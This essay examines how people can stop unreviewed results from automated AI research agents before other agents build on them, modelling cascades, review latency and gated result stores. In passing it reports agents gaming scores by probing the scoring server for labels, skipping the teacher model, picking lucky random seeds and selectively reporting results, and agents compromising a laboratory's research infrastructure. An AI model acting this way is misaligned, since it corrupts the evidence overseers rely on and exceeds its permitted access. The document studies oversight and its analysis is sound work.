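# Intervening before unreviewed results spread through automated research

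## What it means to be able to intervene in time

In automated research, AI agents do work that scientists used to do themselves. An agent here is a program that runs on a large language model and can write code, use tools and choose its next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, applies the term to any system that carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. The stages run from finding an idea to writing and reviewing the paper. In several recent projects, a group of agents works in parallel for days. The agents post findings for each other to read and use them to start new experiments, often before any person has looked at them.

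Some findings will be wrong, and a person who wants to keep errors from spreading has to be able to notice a fault, decide what to do and act while acting still changes the outcome. This is the ability-to-intervene condition. An off switch is not enough to meet it, although the people who run a set of agents nearly always have one. The writers who first worked out the idea, with factories and weapons in mind, explain why.

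### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can interfere at any moment with a machine they have made. He conceded that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver with good brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too late. A machine is dangerous when its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over. With such a machine, Wiener wrote, people had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose. That advice is of limited use in research, because nobody knows beforehand which results will hold up.

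Intervening in time requires information as well as the ability to act. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Another of his examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner could shut it on any day, but he learns six months late that he should have, and he goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell.

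The problem came up again in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premises that most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. On their account, human control needs predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely action with a capacity for timely intervention, and someone who answers for the outcome. They say "timely" can mean anywhere from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. When machines are faster than people, they accept that another system or process may intervene.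 The ability-to-intervene condition is narrower, since it concerns what a person can still do.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do, if it failed, "before a human operator could take corrective action". Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task and with the time from failure to correction, so it can be high even while a person watches. The report distinguishes a person in the loop, whose approval the machine waits for after each task; a person on the loop, who watches and can halt a machine that otherwise carries on; and a person out of the loop, who can do neither. Intervention by a person on the loop is delayed because signals take time to travel and the person needs time to understand that something is wrong and work out a remedy.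 A steering wheel in a self-driving car is "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed, in dense traffic and with an inattentive driver, but it might do real good in a slow car with an attentive driver. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee control either, because, as a footnote adds, approval counts only if the operator has enough information to decide and is not approving as a formality.

These writers reasoned from examples rather than measurements, and Scharre acknowledges that the weapons he has in mind generally did not yet exist when he wrote. They draw distinctions, most of which hold for any fast machine.

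The European Union has since put part of the idea into law in Article 14 of its AI Act, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which dates from July 2026, the people in charge of such a system must be able to monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. The text sets no time limit for any of this, although a lawyer might read one into the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". It also doesn't include the comparison of speeds that worried Wiener.

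### A nominal chance and a real one

A stop button gives a person a nominal chance to intervene, but the chance is real only if it passes four tests.

1. The person notices the fault in time. The factory owner fails here. In research this is hard because a wrong number usually looks just like a right one. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, who let 13 agents at NVIDIA work on one problem for nearly 12 days, report an easy case. An agent posted an untested proposal with a placeholder score of −1. Lower scores were better and no real score could fall below zero, so the entry went straight to the top of the rankings, and the researchers changed the server that afternoon to reject such entries. An error in the third decimal place would have had no such luck.

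2. The person can judge it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker "teacher". On a mathematics task one agent found that whichever answer came up most often tended to be right. It left the teacher out altogether and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. The score that came back was no evidence about learning from a weak teacher, and a person had to look at the method to see why. Outsiders often lack the material to look. Among 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that someone needs to reproduce a run. (A laboratory's own staff may see more than it publishes.)

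3. The person has the authority and the means to stop it. In the NVIDIA run the researchers had both: one evening they shut down the program that launched eight of the agents, rewrote its instructions and restarted it about two hours later. A reviewer who may comment on a result but may not withdraw it has neither. Roff and Moyes tie this to accountability, since there has to be an identifiable person who answers for failing to act.

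4. Stopping it still changes the outcome. For a research result this means acting before the error has gone into something that nobody can take back, or can take back only at great expense: a published claim, say, or a month of computing time.

The tests conflict with one another. Careful judgment takes time, so a reviewer who does well on the second test may fail the fourth. A reviewer who halts everything that looks odd acts early enough, but without judging any of it. People disagree about whether anyone can pass all four tests at the speed of current agents, and some hold that humans' chance to intervene is already mostly nominal.

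### How one agent's output becomes another's input

Following a result around an automated research loop can show where a person could step in. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one such loop in detail. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours to train a fault such as deception out of a small language model.

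Each turn begins with a hypothesis. To form it, the agent reads a survey of earlier methods, which four other agents wrote before the run began, and then the leaderboard, which ranks every method so far by its score. It searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. By this point, two hand-overs have already happened, through the survey and the leaderboard. The survey is the riskier one because a mistake in it would reach all five agents at once.

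To begin the experiment, the agent writes a short paper describing its method, before any results exist, and the program that will carry the method out. Every post in the shared forum includes a snapshot of the code, so agents can extend what their peers wrote. An agent that does this can also inherit a peer's recipe for building training data, including any flaws in it. A monitor, which is a language model, reads the program and approves or rejects it. The monitor looks for cheating and for mismatches between the code and its description, so a method that rests on a false belief can still pass. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes.

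For the analysis, a separate evaluator receives the trained model itself, loads its weights, tests it on several benchmarks and returns the scores. The agent posts the result to the forum, and the leaderboard updates. The agent also keeps a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. Every turn starts in a fresh session with none of the earlier conversation, so the agent depends on notes from its earlier sessions much as it depends on other agents' posts. It then reads the leaderboard again and forms a new hypothesis. Chen and colleagues say that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

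The Anthropic project had much the same parts: nine agents, each with its own workspace, plus a shared forum, a code store and a scoring server. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction and let the agents use one another's findings to decide what to try next.

In the NVIDIA run the hand-overs are easier to see, because the agents worked through Git, the system programmers use to keep every version of their code. Each contribution was a Git commit, a saved and numbered version that could carry code, data or only a written insight. A link from one commit to an earlier one shows that it built on that earlier work. The agents published without human review. The best method at the end was a chain of 73 pieces of code, each importing the one before and altering what it returned, so running the last piece ran all of them. The method built on 144 earlier contributions. Zhang and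 colleagues count 40 of these as reproduced by an account other than the author's.

Even that record is incomplete. Eight of the NVIDIA agents shared one machine and could list one another's running programs, and several of them, including the one that wrote the winning piece, reported choosing an experiment after seeing what their neighbours were running. Influence of this kind leaves no link between commits. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) sets up a smaller environment in which the forum is a folder of files and the agents never address each other directly. One agent can still steer the other's experiments through the findings it publishes, the results it chooses to report or leave out, and how it presents its own direction as the more promising one.

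Trained models may become the most important of these hand-overs. In an early side study, Chen and colleagues had one Claude model work out how to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powers the agents in their main experiments. None of the trained models they report went on to do research. But if a laboratory used models trained this way as researchers, one model's results would be built into the next through training.

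### One wrong number

An invented example introduces the remaining terms. At 09:00, agent A posts that a model answers 71% of a set of test questions correctly. The true figure is 74%, but A's script miscounted some answers. Agents B and C immediately use 71% as their baseline. B tries cleaner training data and gets 73%, and C tries longer training and gets 73.5%. At 11:00 both report a gain, though both changes made the model worse. Agent D reads the two reports, combines the changes and posts the resulting recipe at 13:00. The team plans to start a costly week-long training run on that recipe at 17:00. A reviewer gets to A's post at 13:00, finds the miscount by 14:00, and has withdrawn the number and put the training run on hold by 14:30.

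| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed result | A finding, number, dataset or piece of code that an agent produced and no person has checked | A's 71%, until the reviewer gets to it |
| Descendant | Any later experiment or result that depends on an earlier one | The experiments of B, C and D |
| Fan-out | The number of new experiments that use a given result directly | Two: D uses the 71% only through B and C |
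| Dependency cascade | The growing set of experiments and conclusions that rest, directly or through others, on one result | B and C at 11:00; B, C and D at 13:00 |
| Cycle time | The time from an agent taking up a result to its producing a new one | Two hours |
| Intervention latency | The time a person needs to reach, understand, judge and stop a faulty result, including time in the review queue | Five and a half hours, four of them in the queue |
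| Intervention window | The time before the consequences of a faulty result can no longer be undone at acceptable cost | Eight hours, until the long run starts |
| Gate | A point that a result may not pass until someone or something has made a stated check | A rule that no agent may use the 71% until a second count agrees |
| Provenance record | A machine-readable account of the data, code, agent and earlier results behind a result | A file with B's report that names B, its code and data, and A's 71% |
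| Speculative work | Work that starts on a result while the check of that result is still under way | B's experiment, if it had begun during a recount |
| Rollback | Discarding or redoing everything that depended on a result found to be wrong | Correcting B's and C's reports and dropping D's recipe |

The condition holds here because the latency of five and a half hours is shorter than the eight-hour window. If the post had waited in the queue overnight, the condition would have failed, even though the reviewer would have had the same skill and power to stop the run.

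Some of the affected work is easier to correct than the rest. B and C measured their own scores correctly, so their reports need only a new comparison, which takes a minute. D's experiment no longer has a purpose. An error in the other direction would have been harder to repair. If A had posted 77%, and B had then found a change that raised the score from 74% to 76%, B would have reported a failure and the other agents would probably have left the idea alone. Zhang and colleagues saw later agents cite published failures when they chose what to try, which is sensible if the failures are genuine. A false failure leads agents to skip experiments they would otherwise have run, and no provenance record lists those experiments.

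### Harm through reuse

A's wrong number did no harm at 09:00, unlike a weapon that hits the wrong target, which does its harm immediately. All of the damage came from what other agents built on the number, so there would have been none if no agent had read it.

This gives the reviewer time after the mistake when it is still harmless, which a weapon's operator doesn't have. It also makes halting, the usual remedy, less effective. Halting agent A at 09:05 would have changed nothing, since B and C already had the number. Halting every agent would have helped little if the post stayed on the forum, because agents that start each session by reading shared findings would pick up the 71% again when they restarted. For a car, the "safe state" in Article 14 might be the side of the road. A pipeline reaches a safe state only when no agent can mistake the false result for a true one and someone has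 dealt with all the work that already relies on it.

Scharre's concept of aggregate damage potential comes closest to this. A software flaw in one weapon is probably in every other weapon of the same type, so a military has to count the damage they could all do at once. An army can count its weapons beforehand, but the descendants of a research result keep multiplying while the reviewer reads, at a pace that depends on fan-out and cycle time. They are also not copies of the original. D's recipe might not mention the 71%, and someone who checked only D's work would find sound code, a correct measurement and no reason to look at A.

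## How fast new experiments come to rest on an unchecked result

The 71% result in the example had three descendants when the reviewer withdrew it, and it would have had more if the reviewer had been slower. The number depends on fan-out, cycle time and intervention latency. The calculation is simple, but realistic values for these inputs are harder to find. In 2026, AI laboratories published a good deal about how much work their agents do, less about how long people take to respond, and very little about how often one agent's experiment uses another agent's result.

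### The size of a cascade

Let b stand for the fan-out, t for the cycle time and L for the intervention latency. One cycle after an agent posts a faulty result, other agents have finished b experiments that use it. If agents take up each of those at the same rate, they finish b × b = b² more in the next cycle and b³ in the one after. Before the reviewer stops the result there is time for n = L/t generations, rounded down to a whole number, so the number of descendants is

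b + b² + ... + bⁿ = b(bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1).

(The right-hand side fails at b = 1, where the sum is simply n.)

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 2 and t = 4 hours. A reviewer who stops the result after 8 hours has allowed two generations, or 2 + 4 = 6 descendants. A reviewer who takes three times as long, 24 hours, has allowed six generations and 126 descendants, which is 21 times as many.

| Hours after the post | New descendants, unlimited agents | Total | New descendants, nine agents | Total |
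|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 9 | 23 |
| 20 | 32 | 62 | 9 | 32 |
| 24 | 64 | 126 | 9 | 41 |

With unlimited agents, just over half of the 126 descendants appear in the last four hours, so a reviewer who acts one cycle sooner roughly halves the cascade. Doubling the agents' speed without changing the review process enlarges the cascade exactly as much as doubling the review time, because L and t enter the formula only as a ratio.

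On average, each generation of descendants is larger than the last only if the fan-out, b, is above 1. With b = 1.5, a faulty result has about 31 descendants after 24 hours. With b = 0.5, where half of results are reused, once each, it has fewer than one on average, even if nobody ever withdraws it. People who think most results are never reused will therefore see review as less urgent than people who think agents build on whatever tops the leaderboard, even if they agree about everything else.

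The formula overcounts when experiments merge. In the 71% example, the latency was five and a half hours and the cycle was two hours, which allows two full generations. With a fan-out of two, the formula gives six descendants. There were only three, because agent D combined B's and C's results in a single experiment and no other agent used them. The formula also leaves out experiments that are still running when the reviewer acts, and these need to be stopped too.

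Capacity is the larger correction. If only nine agents are available, they can't finish 16 experiments in the fourth cycle. They finish nine in that cycle and in each one after it, so growth becomes linear and the 24-hour total is 2 + 4 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 41. That is still 76% of the 54 experiments nine agents can finish in 24 hours, and from the twelfth hour on, every agent is working on experiments that rest on the faulty result. A laboratory can also raise the cap by paying for more agents, and with 64 agents the total is back at 126.

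### The parts of latency

Intervention latency has four parts. The result waits until a reviewer gets to it, the reviewer works out what the agent did and whether it is wrong, someone decides what to do, and someone carries the decision out. In the example, waiting took four of the five and a half hours, understanding took one, and deciding and stopping together took the last half-hour.

The wait for review depends on how many other results are ahead and on whether the reviewer can tell which are urgent. Agents are poor at signalling urgency. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer at Anthropic who complained that agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same alarm, as if a juice box that needs opening were as urgent as a bleeding finger. If a laboratory relies on a monitor that reads agents' logs after the fact, the monitor's delay adds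 to the wait.

Understanding agents' results may still be fairly quick. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's nine-agent project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to think of them. But they expect some ideas to be hard to verify if developers reward agents only for outcomes. A more ordinary problem, noted in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, is that seemingly complete work by OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

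Reviewers can decide quickly if stopping would waste little work. A reviewer who is only fairly sure of a fault, and who would have to throw away a week of computing time, will want a second opinion and may have to wait while the other person finishes earlier requests.

An organisation can stop experiments quickly if it is willing to shut down a whole service. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it took a narrower measure and confined its new model Astra to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, shows that over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that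 OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI imposed the restriction for security, not to withdraw a false finding, but the shift is relevant to review because results keep arriving at much the same rate if a laboratory halts one line of work and its researchers give the computers to another.

### The review queue

The time results wait for review grows without limit. In the illustrative pipeline, nine agents with a four-hour cycle produce 9 × 6 = 54 results a day. One reviewer who spends an hour on each result and clears eight a day would check 15% of them, and the backlog would grow by 46 a day. Keeping up would take seven reviewers.

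L has no single value when the backlog is growing. If the reviewer reads posts in the order they arrived, a result posted at the end of the first day has 46 others ahead of it and waits almost six days. One posted at the end of the fifth day has 230 ahead of it and waits nearly 29 days. A fault that waits six days is effectively permanent, because if nine agents kept building on it at the rate in the table, they would have finished 293 descendants before the reviewer opened the post. A reviewer who always opens the newest post catches some faults within the hour but never sees 85% of results.

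Suppose a faulty result starts the day and 41 of the next 54 posts rest on it. If a reviewer picks eight posts at random, about six will be descendants of the faulty result, and the reviewer will spend most of the day reading them. Each could have sound code and a correct measurement, as D's recipe did, and could pass. The reviewer finds the fault only by tracing one of the six back to its source, which requires a provenance record and probably more than an hour.

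A sensible reviewer would instead check whichever results other agents were starting to use. How much this helps depends on how unevenly reuse is spread across results. If three or four results a day attract nearly all the reuse, eight checks are plenty. If reuse is spread evenly, reordering the queue can't make up for a shortage of reviewers.

### Nine agents in five days

The Anthropic project of April 2026 gives some real numbers to set beside these. The agents' task, known as weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion, both from the Qwen family. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

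(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. On one dataset, the models had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on it and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

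The agents shared a forum and code store, and each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to the scoring server to learn its score. They let the agents choose the order of their work because a fixed sequence of steps had made them perform worse in earlier trials. With that freedom, the agents tended to test an idea with an experiment that took little compute before committing to full training, which is good practice and presumably also shortens the cycle time.

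Wen and colleagues give no average cycle time, but they report that one training run took less than two hours. A full cycle may take longer, because it includes planning, coding and analysis, and because some methods need many runs. One method that scored 0.93, for example, trained 16 copies of the student from different random starting points and combined them. The illustrative t = 4 is therefore plausible for small models, and the half-hour training runs in Chen and colleagues' later project suggest that it may be too slow. If a cycle took four hours, 800 agent-hours would produce about 200 results, and if it took two hours, about 400. A reviewer who cleared eight results a day would have got through 40 in the five days.

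Fan-out is harder to infer. The researchers compared three ways of sharing findings: a database that agents searched by keyword, a search tool that they called remotely, and a full copy of every finding inside each agent's sandbox. The copies worked best, because an agent could browse and come across findings it wouldn't have thought to search for. They also gave all nine agents every unreviewed result, which favours a high fan-out about as much as any design could. In the main experiment, each agent had a different, vague starting direction, which probably lowered fan-out. Anthropic reports that without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mostly ones in which a model trains on its own labels, and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times the human baseline. Agents that pursue the same approach have more use for one another's results,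 so a wrong number probably spreads further among them. The different directions may therefore have limited the spread of errors, but nobody measured this.

All nine agents also started from the same helper functions for training models and the same implementations of earlier methods. A mistake in any of these would have had a fan-out of nine in the first cycle. No agent produced that code during the run, so it was not strictly an unreviewed result, but a team that lets agents write its shared tools would face the same risk.

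Some of the agents' scores were worthless. Besides the trick with the most common answer on the mathematics task, agents that had to judge whether programs were correct ran the programs against their own tests and used the results as their answers. On the same task, an agent worked out which language model had written each program and which models were right more often. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, for the five examples they were least sure of. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks that relied on the scoring server only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

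The trick most relevant to cascades was selecting models for lucky scores. An agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the copy with the highest score, and used it to train the next generation. Because that score was partly due to chance, so was the choice the next model inherited, and the agent could repeat the selection on top of it. A single agent had built a chain of models on a result that no reviewer had passed, without using a forum.

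Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a set for tuning methods, because agents could submit as often as they liked. Performance elsewhere is therefore a better guide to what the agents had found than the 0.97 score. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The team also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the null result may be weak evidence about the best one. They suspect that they set up the trial poorly and don't treat the result as a basic limit.

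The project also estimates the cost of a cascade. At $22 per agent-hour, 41 descendants of four hours each would cost about $3,600. That is cheap by the standards of AI research, which is an argument for letting agents carry on and cleaning up afterwards. But the estimate covers only small models, and it excludes the cost of identifying the 41 experiments to discard and of anything people did in the meantime because they believed the results.

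### Waiting for a person as a gate

Nobody had to approve each step in that project. Most agents inside companies work under closer supervision. Anthropic's October 2026 study *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Nathan Wilmers and three colleagues, examines such work among the company's staff, using employment and usage records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, by August agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one.

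Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* specifies that the six-to-one figure covers interactive agents, which a person directs in a session, and leaves out autonomous ones. The two kinds together had overtaken human hours in March. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that Wilmers and colleagues assumed a 40-hour week for people. For agents, they added up running time, including that of any helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, and the ratio doesn't measure how many results anyone has to check.

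It does allow a rough comparison with the invented queue. A researcher with a 40-hour week and a ratio of 19 to one is responsible for 760 agent-hours a week. If each result took four agent-hours, that would be 190 results. A person who did nothing but review, at eight results a day, would clear 40 of them, or 21%. The true share could be well above this, because much of an agent's time goes into chores that produce no finding, or well below it, because few researchers spend their whole week on review.

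Employees cannot read everything their own interactive sessions produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that an employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read one week's output. Hochstein reports that the estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and notes that a week has only 168 hours. The estimate implies more than six million words per person per week. Nobody needs to read most of that, since a finding may fit in a paragraph. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and a reviewer who has to judge code or follow an argument will be slower.

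In the same study, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, quotes the conclusion that the speed of the agents "makes human attention the bottleneck for agent output". A manager would see this waiting as waste, and it is a fair indication of how much gates can reduce throughput.

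The same pause helps people intervene. An agent waiting for a reply can't build on its last result, so a slow reply doesn't add to the cascade in that session. The pause is a loose gate, though, because nobody has specified what the person must check before typing "go on". It also doesn't hold back a result that the agent has already posted where others can read it.

An autonomous session doesn't pause to wait for a person. If an agent in an interactive session spends 80% of its time waiting, a four-hour cycle contains 48 minutes of work, so removing the person shortens the cycle to 48 minutes. In 24 hours, that allows 30 generations instead of six, a fivefold increase even if the agents work no faster. Nine agents then finish 257 descendants of a faulty result instead of 41. They also produce 270 results a day, so a reviewer who clears eight a day sees 3% of them. These figures are illustrative,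 since the 80% applies to interactive sessions in general and research sessions may differ.

People let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In a December 2025 study of its own engineers, Anthropic also reported that the tool took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

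Employees use some of the attention they save to manage agents. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as setting agents up, monitoring them and coordinating their output, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein mentions agents that sort other agents' requests and agents that review each other's work. These arrangements could shorten the wait for the most important results, but they also make a person's view of a result depend on another agent's judgment.

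Code commits per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Wilmers and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how often someone later deleted it, removed it because of a bug or reversed it. This is mildly good news about error rates, though these measures only count faults that somebody noticed. But if the error rate stays the same while output rises fivefold, the number of errors also rises fivefold.

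### Figures from OpenAI and METR

OpenAI's numbers are consistent with this. In its September report, the company said that its research organisation was logging 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August, whereas before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The 3.1 and 5.7 figures have different denominators, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. On the same crude conversion as before, 5.7 agent-workdays a day produces about 80 four-hour results a week, and a full-time reviewer could check half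 of them.

Use varies widely among researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a second November report in the same series, puts the median researcher's daily use in October at $2,400 at list prices and the 90th-percentile researcher's at $23,000. Someone who runs almost ten times as many agents as a colleague has no more hours to review the agents' work, so an average ratio understates the problem for the heaviest users.

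OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar also reports a rate of 58% for analytical work. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could account for part of the rise.

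The hours in these figures are hours of human work, and an agent may need much more or much less time, so they don't give a cycle time. The failure rate also isn't the rate of false findings, since many failed tasks end in a crash or an admission that something didn't work, which misleads nobody. The rise does indicate that people are becoming less involved. In the six months before the September report, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. Each intervention was a chance to notice a fault before the result spread. As more tasks succeed without help, there are fewer of these chances, and someone has to create them deliberately.

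METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied the overall pace of research at Anthropic. It had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Its main estimate, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but describes that share as very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

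The estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement, and progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speedup would help others go faster.

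Staff told METR that AI contributes to research at Anthropic mainly as an assistant and not through fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In most of the company's research, then, a person is still involved somewhere between one result and the next, so the formula with unchecked reuse describes only part of it. This human involvement would also help explain why agents can work 19 hours for each human hour while progress only doubles. Much of what the agents produce seems to lead nowhere, which suggests a low average fan-out.

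METR identified three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. With a new model finished every month or two, there may be only weeks to check a promising finding before someone uses it in training the next one. If the finding is false, removing its influence could then mean repeating the training run. Most findings are never used to train a large model, and those that are probably receive more scrutiny than a forum post.

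### What log data would show

These figures cover hours, spending, success rates and benchmark scores, but not how deep or wide a cascade gets. They constrain t and, more loosely, the length of the queue, but barely constrain b. Wen and colleagues report that their agents shared findings and code, but not how often one agent built on another's work.

The NVIDIA run comes closest to measuring this speed. Its agents built the winning chain of 73 pieces of code in under 12 days, so each link took at most about four hours on average. This confirms that agents can keep building on unreviewed results for days at a stretch. But Zhang and colleagues counted backwards from the winner, which is bound to have an unusually long ancestry. To measure cascades, one would have to start from an ordinary result, or one that turned out to be false, and count the later results that build on it.

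Fan-out, cycle time and depth can be calculated from a log that records, for every posted result, when it was posted, which later experiments imported its code, trained on its data or used its number as a baseline, and when each of those experiments finished. If the log also recorded when a reviewer opened the result, reached a verdict and withdrew it, the latency could be split into its parts. Commit histories like NVIDIA's already contain much of the data on posting and reuse, and so might the forum posts and code snapshots that Wen and colleagues stored outside the sandboxes.

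The distribution of fan-out would be more useful than its average. An average of 0.8 could mean that nearly every result gets used about once, or that one result in fifty becomes everybody's baseline and the rest go unused. In the second case, a reviewer with eight checks a day could protect the pipeline quite well by checking those baselines.

The influence of what an agent reads is the hardest kind to log. If agents fetch findings from a server, the server can record every request. But the arrangement that worked best for Wen and colleagues gave each agent a full copy of the findings in its own sandbox. A finding can then change what an agent tries next without leaving a trace outside that agent's transcript.

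## The case for holding results until a person has checked them

A human gate stops agents from using a result until a person has accepted it, so no other results can build on it while it waits for review, however long that takes. With a gate on agent A's 71%, agents B, C and D would never have used the number. The reviewer who found the miscount at 14:00 would have had only one figure to correct, even if they had not found it until the following Monday.

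With a gate, a reviewer can also spend an extra day reading carefully, which delays the result but doesn't let an error spread. A gate is safer when people fail to act, too. If the reviewer falls ill or forgets the request, work on that result stops, whereas it would continue in a laboratory that relies on someone to object.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add a reason specific to AI research. A flaw that gets into a trained model may be impossible to detect, and fixing it is expensive because the laboratory has to retrain the model. On this view, a check before the training run is worth a wait of some days.

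### How software enforces a gate

A written instruction not to use unreviewed results would work only if every agent obeyed it. A laboratory would do better to build the rule into the system that stores the results. The software would then give each result a state, such as "unreviewed", and control who may change that state and what other agents may do with the result in the meantime.

| State | Who may set it | What other agents may do |
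|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent doing the work | Nothing; they cannot see it |
| Submitted | The same agent, once it has attached its code, data and evidence | Nothing; only the reviewer can see it |
| Accepted | The reviewer | Read it and build on it |
| Blocked | The reviewer, with a reason | Nothing, until the first agent repairs and resubmits it |
| Withdrawn | The reviewer, after an earlier acceptance | See that it is withdrawn, and stop using it |

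The hard part is controlling what agents may read. Barring an agent from importing a file is simple, but an agent that has only seen "71%" in a forum can still use that number to choose its next experiment. The gate therefore has to hide unchecked results as well as block their import. It also has to hide unchecked reports of failure, since a false one does harm as soon as other agents read it. Under this gate, the Anthropic team that gave all nine agents a full copy of every finding would have had to leave out the findings not yet accepted.

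Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a similar system for agents in general. An agent submits a claim that a task is finished, along with a record of the supporting evidence and any missing evidence. A software verifier then checks 11 conditions. Among other things, the claim must describe finished work and not a partial fix, the evidence must be strong enough, the facts behind it must be current, and it must be clear who is responsible. If any condition fails or is in doubt, the system withholds the claim. The verifier can read the work but not change it, because if it repaired a faulty result, it would then be approving its own work.

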